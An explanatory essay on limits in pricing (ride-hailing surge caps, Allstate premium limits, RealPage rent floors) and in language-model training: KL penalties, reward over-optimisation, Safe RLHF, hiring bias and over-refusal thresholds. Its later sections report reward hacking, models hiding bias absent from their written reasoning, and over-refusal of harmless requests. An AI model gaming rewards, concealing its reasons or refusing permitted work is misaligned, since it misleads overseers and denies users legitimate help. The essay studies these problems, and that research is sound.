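With the cap, rides go to whoever is near a free driver, so each of the 150 people has a two-in-three chance of getting one. Of the 120 who would have paid $30, 80 get a ride and save $10 each, and 40 get no ride. Of the 30 who would pay $20 but not $30, 20 get a ride they would not otherwise have had.

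Economists measure overall welfare by adding what riders would have paid beyond the fare to what drivers and the company receive beyond their costs. Suppose every $10 increase in the fare deters 30 riders and attracts 20 drivers. At $30, the 120 people who ride value their trips at $50 on average, so they gain $20 each, or $2,400 in total. With the fare capped at $20, the 100 people who ride value their trips at $45 on average, so they gain $25 each, or $2,500 in total. Drivers and Uber lose $10 on each of those 100 rides and an average of $5 on each of the 20 rides that no longer happen, a total of $1,100. Riders as a group therefore gain $100, but total welfare falls by $1,000.

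Most of that loss comes from the lottery. If the 100 rides went to the people who valued them most, the total would fall by only $167.

A cap can also increase the number of rides if the company has been overcharging. At a multiplier of 4, only 90 people in the example would want a ride, although 140 drivers would be available. A cap at 3 would raise the number of rides from 90 to 120. In Bibler and Tremblay's model (*Price Caps on Platforms using Dynamic Pricing*, 2026), a cap can improve welfare, but it reduces welfare if it lowers both prices and the number of rides.

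### Nevada after the cap

According to a column in The Nevada Independent, Nevada limited surge pricing during declared emergencies, and the limit took effect when the pandemic began. Uber reports that reliability in Las Vegas then fell dramatically and that the governor eventually created an exemption. Uber has an interest in that account, but Bibler and Tremblay tested the effect of ending the cap using a sample of ride receipts from users across the United States.

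They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Nevada with the change elsewhere over the same period. If fares had risen by 20% in Nevada and 6% in other states, for example, they would have attributed the 14-point difference to the end of the cap.

| Effect of ending the cap | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Fares | +11% to 17% |
| Number of rides | +13% to 16% |
| Welfare | up to $145,000–180,000 a day, or +12% to 19% |

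Fares rose immediately and stayed higher. Because the number of rides rose too, the cap appears to have been the harmful kind that keeps drivers off the road. Some riders may not have shared in the total gain, because those who had found rides under the cap now paid more, and their benefit, if any, was a shorter or more certain wait.

A rise in demand would also have increased both fares and rides, so the main risk is that Las Vegas was recovering from the pandemic at a different pace from other places. Carballa-Smichowski (2026), discussing *Price Caps on Platforms Using Dynamic Pricing*, considered the research design clean and praised its check for the effect of Covid restrictions, but suggested further checks. He noted that the effects on fares and rides were statistically significant in percentage terms but not in absolute amounts, and asked whether riders had switched to shorter trips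 or cheaper ride types.

His larger criticism concerned welfare. He asked Bibler and Tremblay to define whose welfare they were measuring, and understood them to be using the change in price times quantity. That reading doesn't fit their headline figures, since price times quantity would have grown by at least 25%. He also pointed out that their simple model leaves out waiting times and ride quality. If removing the cap shortened waits, riders gained more than fares and ride numbers alone would suggest.

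The study also estimated the effect of capping the platform's commission, its share of the fare, at 15%. This would have raised welfare by 31% compared with the price cap, a larger gain than from just removing the price cap. On a $20 fare, the driver gets $15 if the platform takes 25% and $17 if it takes 15%. The higher pay attracts drivers without raising fares.

Unlike the changes in fares and rides, the 31% is a prediction from a model. A platform might respond to a commission cap by charging riders another way. Sullivan (2024), in *Price Controls in a Multi-Sided Market*, warns that food delivery platforms facing such caps may raise customers' fees, although restaurants may offset this by lowering their own prices. Uber charged Houston riders a separate booking fee of $2.30 in 2017, so a commission cap would have to cover such fees too.

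The Regional Transportation Commission of Southern Nevada, a public agency, funded the study.

### Surge pricing compared with a single price level

Castillo compared surge pricing with a simulated system in which fares depended only on distance and duration, with Uber free to choose the overall level. Surge pricing raised total welfare by 2.15% of gross revenue. The gains and losses were uneven:

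- Riders gained 3.57% of gross revenue, and riders at all income levels benefited.
- Drivers lost 0.98%. Those who worked long hours lost the most, especially women.
- Uber's current profits fell by 0.50%.

The total depends heavily on the modelling. It was 3.53% in Castillo's January 2020 draft and 1.59% in the October draft. But in all three versions, riders gained while drivers and Uber lost.

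The October draft gives three reasons for this pattern. Surge pricing saves time for riders and drivers, but riders value their time more. It gives scarce rides to people who will pay more for them, which benefits riders but makes little difference to drivers. It also allows lower fares at quiet times. With a single price level, Uber would have to set fares above the surge-pricing average all week to avoid shortages at busy times.

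These results are a poor guide to the cost of a cap. Castillo's simulated company could raise its ordinary fares when it gave up surge pricing, whereas Nevada's cap held fares down. That difference probably explains part of the contrast between Nevada's gain of 12% to 19% and Houston's 2.15%, but the Nevada figure is also a share of welfare, while the Houston figure is a share of revenue. A cap at 2 in Houston would have affected only a small minority of trips.

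The two studies also differ on how strongly riders react to fares. Bibler and Tremblay estimate that a 1% fare increase reduces the number of rides people want by more than 2.3%. In Castillo's October draft, the reduction is less than 1% even in the long run. When riders react less to price, a ride is typically worth more to them beyond its fare, so they lose more when a cap leaves them without one.

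Drivers' losses may also vary by place. UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing’s Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers* describes a study of two Chinese cities, which found that surge pricing could raise drivers' overall income and that part-time drivers gained most and full-time drivers least. Both studies suggest that people who drive for a living benefit least from surge pricing, so a cap that removes it would not necessarily hurt them most.

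### Ceilings in emergencies

Welfare calculations count a dollar equally whoever pays it, so a ride for someone who would pay $60 to avoid walking home in the rain counts for more than a ride for someone who can afford only $25 to reach a hospital. Castillo's finding that riders at every income level gained partly addresses this problem, but it comes from about three weeks of ordinary trading in one city. In the January draft, the only riders who lost were those a ceiling would be meant to help, who travelled when fares were highest, during a couple of hours on Friday afternoons and around midday on Saturdays.

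The argument for a ceiling is strongest when higher fares can't bring out more drivers. Suppose a snowstorm leaves exactly 100 drivers on the road in the earlier example, whatever the fare. The balancing multiplier is then about 3.7. A cap at 2 lowers the fare from about $37 to $20 without reducing the number of rides, although it changes who gets one. In most emergencies, some drivers probably respond to higher pay, so a cap reduces the number of rides, but by less than on an ordinary busy night.

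Trust is another reason to cap prices. A columnist in Washington Monthly argued that capping surge prices in emergencies would leave many people worse off, and compared the choice to one between a raffle and a charity auction. The columnist acknowledged that most people prefer the raffle, and cited Michael Munger's explanation that great need makes a purchase feel coerced even when the seller did not create the need. Welfare estimates based on fares and rides do not include that resentment, but it may lose a company customers. Uber seems to have weighed such losses even in ordinary times. Castillo's October draft found that Uber's overall price level in Houston was well below the level that would have maximised short-run profit, and suggested that the company was giving up profit to keep riders.

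In July 2014, Uber agreed with New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, to cap fares during "abnormal disruptions of the market", a phrase from a state law passed in the late 1970s, when heating-oil prices were rising. The disruptions included extreme weather, power shortages, strikes and war, according to City A.M.'s *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general*. The agreement was to last three years, and Uber also promised a national policy, according to Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*. Schneiderman had criticised Uber's surge pricing. Critics had also accused the company of price gouging during Hurricane Sandy, as Snyder (2014) reported in *Emergency in New York?*.

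The cap was the highest price charged in the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest prices charged on different days. For example, if the highest multipliers on the four busiest days were 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 3, the cap would be 3. Excluding the top three prevented a single night such as New Year's Eve from setting the limit. Because the cap depended on recent prices, a storm after two quiet months would bring a lower cap, and probably a larger shortage, than the same storm after two busy months.

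Uber says it still caps surge pricing in an area when circumstances warrant it, such as during major emergencies that affect public safety. Its public explanation includes no formula for the cap, so riders cannot check whether a fare complies with it.

Nevada's experience suggests that a cap's duration also matters. Its cap was designed for disasters lasting a few days but stayed in force through a long public-health emergency, when drivers had time to find other work or stop driving. An emergency cap is easier to justify if it expires after a fixed period unless officials renew it.

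### Allstate's limits on premium changes

A company can also limit how much a price changes. Insurers have a reason to do this when a new risk model produces premiums very different from current ones, since a sudden large increase may cause hardship or lead customers to leave. In 2013 Allstate, a large US insurer, asked Maryland's regulators to approve a gradual transition to new premiums for about 93,000 car-insurance customers. The regulators demanded details, and Allstate supplied figures for every customer. The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology, analysed the figures with Consumer Reports.

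For each customer, the filing gave the current six-month premium, the premium indicated by the new risk model, and the premium Allstate proposed to charge. The last depended partly on a "retention model", which used dozens of characteristics to predict how likely a customer was to stay after a price change. The Markup's account of its methods identifies three groups:

- The 48,700 customers in the first group would have received a discount of at most 0.5%, or none. The median customer was owed $150.04 and would have received $1.92.
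- Another 42,191 would have paid up to about 5% more, although the median increase due was 21.8%.
- The remaining 1,831 would have paid between 9.5% and 20% more. All of them were already paying at least $1,883.97, more than twice the median premium.

Despite the retention model's complexity, a decision tree with only three levels of questions correctly grouped 99.69% of customers in a test sample. For customers due a large increase, the current premium was the most important factor in whether they faced the 5% or the 20% limit. The table gives figures for four customers.

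| Customer | Current premium | Change due | Change proposed | Share of the change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 36 | about $7,522 | −$3,772 | −$26 | 0.7% |
| Woman, 45 | $1,500 | −$807 | −$3 | 0.4% |
| Woman, 42 | $3,611 | +$1,165 | +$706 | 61% |
| Woman, 42 | $1,885 | +$1,167 | +$86 | 7% |

The limits would have reduced the increases for both 42-year-old women, but by very different amounts. The new model calculated almost the same dollar increase for each, and the one already paying more would have had to pay $620 of it at once. For the first two customers, the limit would have withheld nearly all of the discount they were due under Allstate's own model.

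If the risk estimates stayed the same and Allstate applied the same limits at every six-month renewal, the woman paying $3,611 would reach her indicated premium after two renewals, and the woman paying $1,885 after ten, or five years. The 36-year-old man would need 139 renewals, or about 69 years, to get his full discount. With a limit of 10% in either direction, he would get it after seven renewals.

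A customer whose premium rises sharply may shop around, but one who is owed a discount probably doesn't know it. A company that sets limits to prevent cancellations therefore has good reason to soften increases and little reason to pass on discounts. Rich Piazza, chief actuary at Louisiana's insurance department, objected that Allstate wanted to charge people more if they were unlikely to leave, which had nothing to do with the cost of insuring them.

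The withheld discounts would have totalled more than $10.5 million in the first six months, with older customers heavily affected. Among the 16,570 customers aged 63 or over, 70.8% were owed a discount. The median discount owed was $163.79, but the median proposed was $1.64. The largest increases would have gone disproportionately to men, to people aged 41 to 62 and to residents of areas where more than 75% of people were not white. A price limit can therefore create differences between groups even if its formula does not include group membership, and checking that every change stayed within its limit would not reveal this.

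Maryland rejected the plan in May 2014. Geoffrey Cabin, the regulator who wrote the letter, said that Allstate had failed to limit increases equally for customers with similar risks. Allstate maintains that it withdrew the filing, and it called the reporting misleading because the plan never took effect. It said the plan was meant to "minimize customer disruption and provide competitive prices." An Allstate lawyer had earlier defended the method as more consistent than the ad hoc judgements it replaced. In a later dispute with Georgia's regulators, the company argued that its rate changes did not harm customers because they left total revenue unchanged, though such a plan can still keep some people's premiums far above what their risk justifies.

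The figures come from one proposal in one state, and Allstate uses different versions elsewhere. In 2020 The Markup found retention models in the company's current plans in at least ten states, but could not obtain the customer figures needed to test them. By then at least 18 states and Washington, D.C., had issued statements prohibiting "price optimization", a loose term for basing premiums partly on factors other than risk.

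### Floors and ceilings in rent software

US antitrust officials alleged a similar imbalance in software from RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords. The government sued the company in August 2024, alleging that it used competing landlords' private data to align their prices. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), part of the complaint concerned limits on the recommended rents. The software calculated a floor and a ceiling from competitors' data. The complaint alleged that it had a "hard floor", below which it would not recommend a rent, and a "soft ceiling", which its recommendations could exceed.

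The settlement, filed in November 2025, requires limits that work equally in both directions. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage must let landlords allow recommendations below the floor by the same percentage as above the ceiling. For example, if the range is $1,800 to $2,200 and a landlord permits recommendations up to 5% above it ($2,310), the software must also permit them down to 5% below it ($1,710). When the software limits how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's, the maximum increase and decrease must be the same percentage, which the landlord must choose.

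If Maryland had applied the same principle to Allstate, some customers would have received discounts of up to 20%, just as others faced increases of up to 20%. Symmetrical limits alone don't make a price fair, because a recommendation within them can still be too high if the model relies on competitors' private data. The settlement therefore also bars RealPage from using such data to generate recommendations, with narrow exceptions, and restricts the use of such data in training. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. By July 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) was describing the judgment as entered in court.

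Renters had brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software helped landlords collude to raise rents. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. The money compensates renters for past rents, and any effect of the new limits will appear only in future rents.

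## Language models and penalties in training

Developers restrain language models largely through training, because a model's answer is a passage of text and can't be capped like a price, which is a single number. The penalty they have used most measures how much the model differs from an earlier version, rather than measuring bias or harm.

That penalty is part of a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same request and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then score any answer. The language model writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. But the reward model sometimes gives a bad answer a high score, and training then makes that answer more likely too.

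### The pull towards the starting model

To limit this, training maximises

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

Here π is the set of probabilities the new model gives to possible answers, π₀ is the corresponding set for the starting model, and E[r] is the average reward of answers drawn from π. KL(π‖π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the new model gives more probability to answers that the starting model rarely gave. The penalty weight, β, has the same role as λ in earlier sections.

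For any one request, the best possible π is

π = π₀·exp(r/β)/Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call this solution π*. Some rearranging turns the objective into β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). Training cannot change the first term, and the second costs nothing only when π equals π*.

Suppose a model can give a vague, a good or a bad answer to a request. The reward model scores these answers 0, 1 and 5, but the 5 is an error and should be 0.

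| | Vague answer | Good answer | Bad answer | Average score | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| β = 5 | 54.4% | 43.2% | 2.5% | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| β = 2 | 44.0% | 47.1% | 8.9% | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| β = 1 | 19.1% | 33.7% | 47.2% | 2.70 | 0.34 |

At β = 1, the probability of the bad answer rises from 1% to 47%. The average score increases sixfold, but the answers are worse than before training. At β = 5, the probability of the bad answer rises only to 2.5%. The formula multiplies the odds of the bad answer relative to the vague one by exp(5/β), which is 148 at β = 1 and 2.7 at β = 5.

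The stronger penalty also slows useful learning. If the reward model had correctly scored the bad answer at 0, training would have raised the good answer from 39% to 63% at β = 1, but only to 44% at β = 5.

### Over-optimised rewards

In the table, true worth rises and then falls as β drops, while the score keeps climbing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it judge 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those judgements. They then trained a language model against a small reward model and tracked the large one's score.

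The large model's score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, it followed the curve

true score = d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The same problem appeared without any training, when the language model wrote n answers and the small reward model picked its favourite. A similar formula, fitted on values of n up to 1,000, held up at 60,000.

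The popular KL penalty raised the small reward model's score at any given distance from the starting model but left the large one's unchanged. Gao and colleagues compare its effect to stopping training early. It could keep a model from going past the peak in the large reward model's score, but it didn't raise that peak. The researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments and caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

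Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the problem to the amount of preference data used to train the reward model. They used a judge with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. A developer who wants a better model as well as a safer stopping point therefore has reason to collect more comparisons before tuning β.

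### Clipped updates

Much recent training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. A model can exploit fewer scoring errors in a rule like this than in a learned reward model, which weakens the case for a KL penalty. The researchers dropped the penalty for a different reason. They considered it unnecessary because a model that learns to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway.

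They rely instead on clipping, which they took from an older algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. Training draws a batch of answers from the current model and then updates the model in several small steps. Let ρ be the probability that the updated model gives to a token (a word or part of one), divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the batch. Let A be the advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above the average for its group. Training maximises the average of

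min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good answer to more than 1.2 times its old value brings no further gain in training. The ceiling for a token with a probability of 1% is therefore 1.2%, while the ceiling for a token at 90% is 108%, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The researchers found that this imbalance discouraged rare choices and made answers too similar, so they raised the upper limit to 1.28 times the old value.

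With the full recipe, the open model Qwen2.5-32B scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% using the researchers' basic version of GRPO. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had reached 47% with the same model. The published breakdown doesn't isolate the effect of removing the KL penalty, so it is unknown whether, or how much, that step helped.

Clipping limits how much a token's probability can change in each batch, but not how much it can change over many batches. If the probability can grow by a fifth with each batch, it can go from 1% to over 50% in 22 batches. In the example with three answers, clipping would have delayed the rise of the bad answer without preventing it.

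Other developers have taken various positions on the KL penalty:

- *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) keeps it, but periodically replaces the starting model in the formula with the latest version. The penalty then restrains recent movement and lets the total distance grow.
- *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.
- *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics, drops it because two chips did not have enough memory for both the model and its reference copy.
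- *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also uses no KL penalty.

The Nemotron recipe trains on answers that may come from a version of the model a few updates old, so it weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability in that version. It caps this weight at 4. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that such a cap introduces a small bias but makes updates steadier.

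These examples come from developers who publish their methods. *DAPO* points out that OpenAI did not release the key details of how it trained its o1 reasoning model. The choice of algorithm may also matter less than these examples suggest. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports using a standard algorithm and attributes essentially all of its gains from this stage of training to better data and practice environments.

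Removing the KL penalty can make training fail. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task, and its errors increased as training went on. The penalty there measured distance from a recent version of the model, so it served more to stabilise the updates than to keep the model close to its starting point.

A weak penalty may not keep training stable. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) describes a run on arithmetic puzzles with a penalty weight of 0.001, in which the reward fell to zero around step 900. In a separate run without clipping, a strong enough penalty kept training stable. The suggested explanation is that the penalty limits only average movement, so a few unusual examples can still cause damaging updates.

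### Separate scores for help and harm

A penalty on distance applies equally to harmful and useful changes. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) scored harm separately. Their annotators ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A detailed reply to a question about becoming a serial killer could therefore rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

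From these rankings, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The language model then had to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost within a limit. Training maximises

E[r] − λ·(E[c] − limit)

where c is the cost of an answer and λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls once it doesn't. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that read images, gives the update as

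ln λ(new) = ln λ + α·λ·(E[c] − limit)

with α as the step size. Suppose λ is 1, α is 0.1 and the average cost is 2 above the limit. The multiplier rises to 1.22, so harm counts for more in the next update. If the cost then drops to 1 below the limit, the multiplier eases back to 1.08.

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their test requests. After three rounds of training, the figure was 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model above the original on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps mean that judges would prefer the final model's answers about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

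The multiplier was not the only cause of the improvement, because researchers also attacked the model with requests between rounds and added the successful ones to the training data. A better test of the multiplier is the comparison with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed safety. Weights of 1 and 2 came closer to the multiplier's results but still improved the model less. GPT-4 judged this comparison, so the results depend on how that model rates answers.

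Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to stay within the limit, but they applied it to the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that each answer complies. Very safe answers can therefore offset unsafe ones, a problem that Peng, Guo and colleagues later described as "safety compensation". The limit's effectiveness also depends on the accuracy of the cost model, and the one that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation misjudged whether an answer was safe about 14% of the time.

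A model can also meet the limit in testing by luck, so one successor, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), requires statistical confidence that the limit holds. If the limit is zero and a model's measured average cost is −0.1, with a standard error of 0.1, the original method would accept the model, but a 95% confidence requirement would reject it because the true average could plausibly be as high as 0.06. The guarantee still applies only to the average cost, not to the cost of each output.

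Researchers have not agreed on how to handle the multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text, which makes it a form of post-processing. Other papers keep the original design, including *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released and puts a maximum on the multiplier.

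### Bias in hiring decisions

Employers now use language models to screen job applicants, and the simplest safeguard against bias is an instruction to ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real CVs with names that suggested the candidate was Black or white and male or female, then compared how often each group got an interview.

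With a simple prompt, the instructions kept bias close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. The racial gap in one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Under the same conditions, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

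Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the mentions of diversity in Meta's description of its culture were causing the bias, but it stayed about the same when they deleted those mentions.

The bias did not show in the models' written reasoning. In one test, changing the applicant's name reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender for any of them. A penalty for such mentions would not have applied to any of these decisions. More generally, penalising a visible sign of misconduct can teach a model to hide the sign while continuing the misconduct.

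Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. They averaged the activations for text about each of two groups and took the difference as the direction, u, that encodes the trait. While the model runs, the edit replaces each activation v with

v − (v·u − b)·u

where v·u measures how far v lies along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If text about white candidates averages 3 along the direction and text about Black candidates averages 7, the edit sets every activation to 5. The rest of the activation does not change.

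The edit brought every measured gap below 2.5 points, and most below 1. It even worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although Karvonen and Marks had found the direction using different, artificial examples.

The edit reduced some models' ability more than others'. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B each lost less than half a point. Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 points, and the smaller Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7, from 73.2% to 69.5%. A developer would therefore have to measure the drop for each model. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have. It covers only traits for which someone has found a direction. The tests treated race and gender as having two values each.

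### Fairness penalties in fine-tuning

Bias can also enter through the reward model if the people whose preferences it learns are prejudiced or unrepresentative. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) trained reward models under fairness constraints, again using Lagrange multipliers. One version applies demographic parity by requiring the model to predict people's preferred answers with about the same average confidence for every group.

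They tested the results on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, some of them deliberately ambiguous. For example, a question may describe two people and ask which is bad at mathematics, when the only correct answer is that nobody can tell. A bias score of zero means that wrong answers do not lean towards the stereotype. The table shows results for the ambiguous questions under the parity constraint.

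| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

Bias fell in all three models with almost no loss of accuracy, but only one model's bias fell by more than half. In another test, using the reward model to pick the best of ten answers reduced average toxicity by more than half for Gemma and by less than 10% for the other two. The "before" figures for BBQ come from the original language models, not from an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the constraint and how much from the extra training.

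The KL penalty can work against a fairer reward because it preserves the starting model's behavior, including its bias. Choi and colleagues show that a large β keeps both the model's abilities and its prejudices. They also prove that fine-tuning can widen a fairness gap by at most √(2·KL), but this guarantee is loose, since a divergence of only 0.02 would allow the gap to grow by 20 percentage points. *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment* (2025) reports that a KL-based penalty stopped a Llama model from learning to avoid gender stereotypes.

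Moderate fairness penalties tend to do best, as they did on the public datasets. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) studied a text classifier whose explanations matched human ones better for some groups than for others. This gap narrowed steadily as the penalty weight increased. Weights of 0.3 and 0.5 narrowed it substantially with a small loss in classification performance, but performance suffered when the penalty became too strong.

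### Ability lost to safety training

Safety training can make a model worse at unrelated tasks, a loss that researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model to the safety-trained one. If a model solves 80% of a set of problems before safety training and 74% afterwards, the tax is 6 percentage points.

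*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets. Better safety came with a larger loss of general ability. An earlier study in the survey found that RLHF weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy it tested was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, but a slight loss remained.

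How much reasoning ability a model loses in safety training depends on the training method. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without losing reasoning ability if it is trained with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every number in a weight matrix, while LoRA freezes the matrix and adds the product of two much thinner matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank of 32 leaves about 262,000 numbers to adjust instead of 16.8 million. Like a KL penalty, LoRA keeps the model close to its starting point, but it does so by limiting the kinds of change that training can make and does not penalize distance.

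*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other remedies, including freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning and using safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning. Given such results, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that developers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must reduce the other.

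Such measurements need a control, because fine-tuning on any narrow set of examples can make a model forget other skills. The definition in *SAVeR²* attributes the whole drop to safety training. Training a second copy on the same number of unrelated examples would show how much of the drop is specific to safety training. Tests of mathematics and coding also don't measure the model's refusal of harmless requests, which users notice more directly.

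## Chatbot refusals and where to set the threshold

Developers can train a chatbot's language model to refuse some requests, as methods with a harm limit do. They can also use a separate program, usually a smaller model called a safety classifier, to score each request or answer for harm and block anything above a threshold. They can move that threshold without changing the language model, but they have to retrain the model or rewrite its standing instructions to change a learned refusal.

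When a score is high, the product can block the request, give a partial answer that leaves out dangerous details, or pass the request to a weaker model, which is known as a fallback. Any of these can restrict a harmless request. Researchers call a model's refusal of a harmless request over-refusal.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It therefore blocks 950 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones, so 84% of its blocks are mistakes. This share is high despite the low error rate because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1.

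The table adds two other thresholds for the same invented filter.

| Block if the score exceeds | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 800 | 999 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 950 | 4,995 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 990 | 19,980 | 95% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 blocks about 27 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. Lowering it again to 0.2 blocks about 375 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. A developer might accept that many to prevent the chatbot from helping with a biological weapon, but not to prevent it from writing an insulting joke.

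If a missed harmful request costs C times as much as a wrongful block, and a request has a probability p of being harmful, blocking is worthwhile when p·C > 1 − p, or

p > 1/(1 + C)

With C = 99, the filter should block anything with more than a 1% chance of harm. With a fallback to a weaker model, a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer. If that makes a wrongful block a tenth as bad, and the weaker model cannot do the harm in question, C rises to 990 and the cut-off falls to about 0.1%. A company with a good fallback therefore has reason to restrict more requests.

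### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal by sending a model harmless prompts and counting the refusals. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. For OR-Bench, released in 2024, Cui and colleagues used language models to produce about 80,000 seemingly harmful prompts. Both sets contain prompts chosen to confuse a model, so researchers can use them to compare models but not to estimate how often ordinary users are wrongly refused.

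Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests them with harmless requests on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table gives results from the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, including how often each model handled harmful requests safely.

| Model and setting | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, developer interface | 96.94% | 0.01% |
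| Fable 5, Claude.ai | 98.51% | 0.49% |
| Opus 4.8, developer interface | 97.46% | 0.35% |
| Opus 4.8, Claude.ai | 98.79% | 0.49% |
| Sonnet 4.6, developer interface | 97.71% | 0.40% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Claude.ai | 98.29% | 0.91% |

Anthropic adds standing instructions to each conversation on Claude.ai. For Fable 5, these instructions roughly halved the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests, from 3.1% to 1.5%, but raised the rate of refusals of harmless requests from almost zero to about 0.5%. The trade-off was especially favourable for suicide and self-harm, where the share of long conversations that Fable 5 handled appropriately rose from 58% to 96%, while refusals of harmless questions rose from zero to 0.45%.

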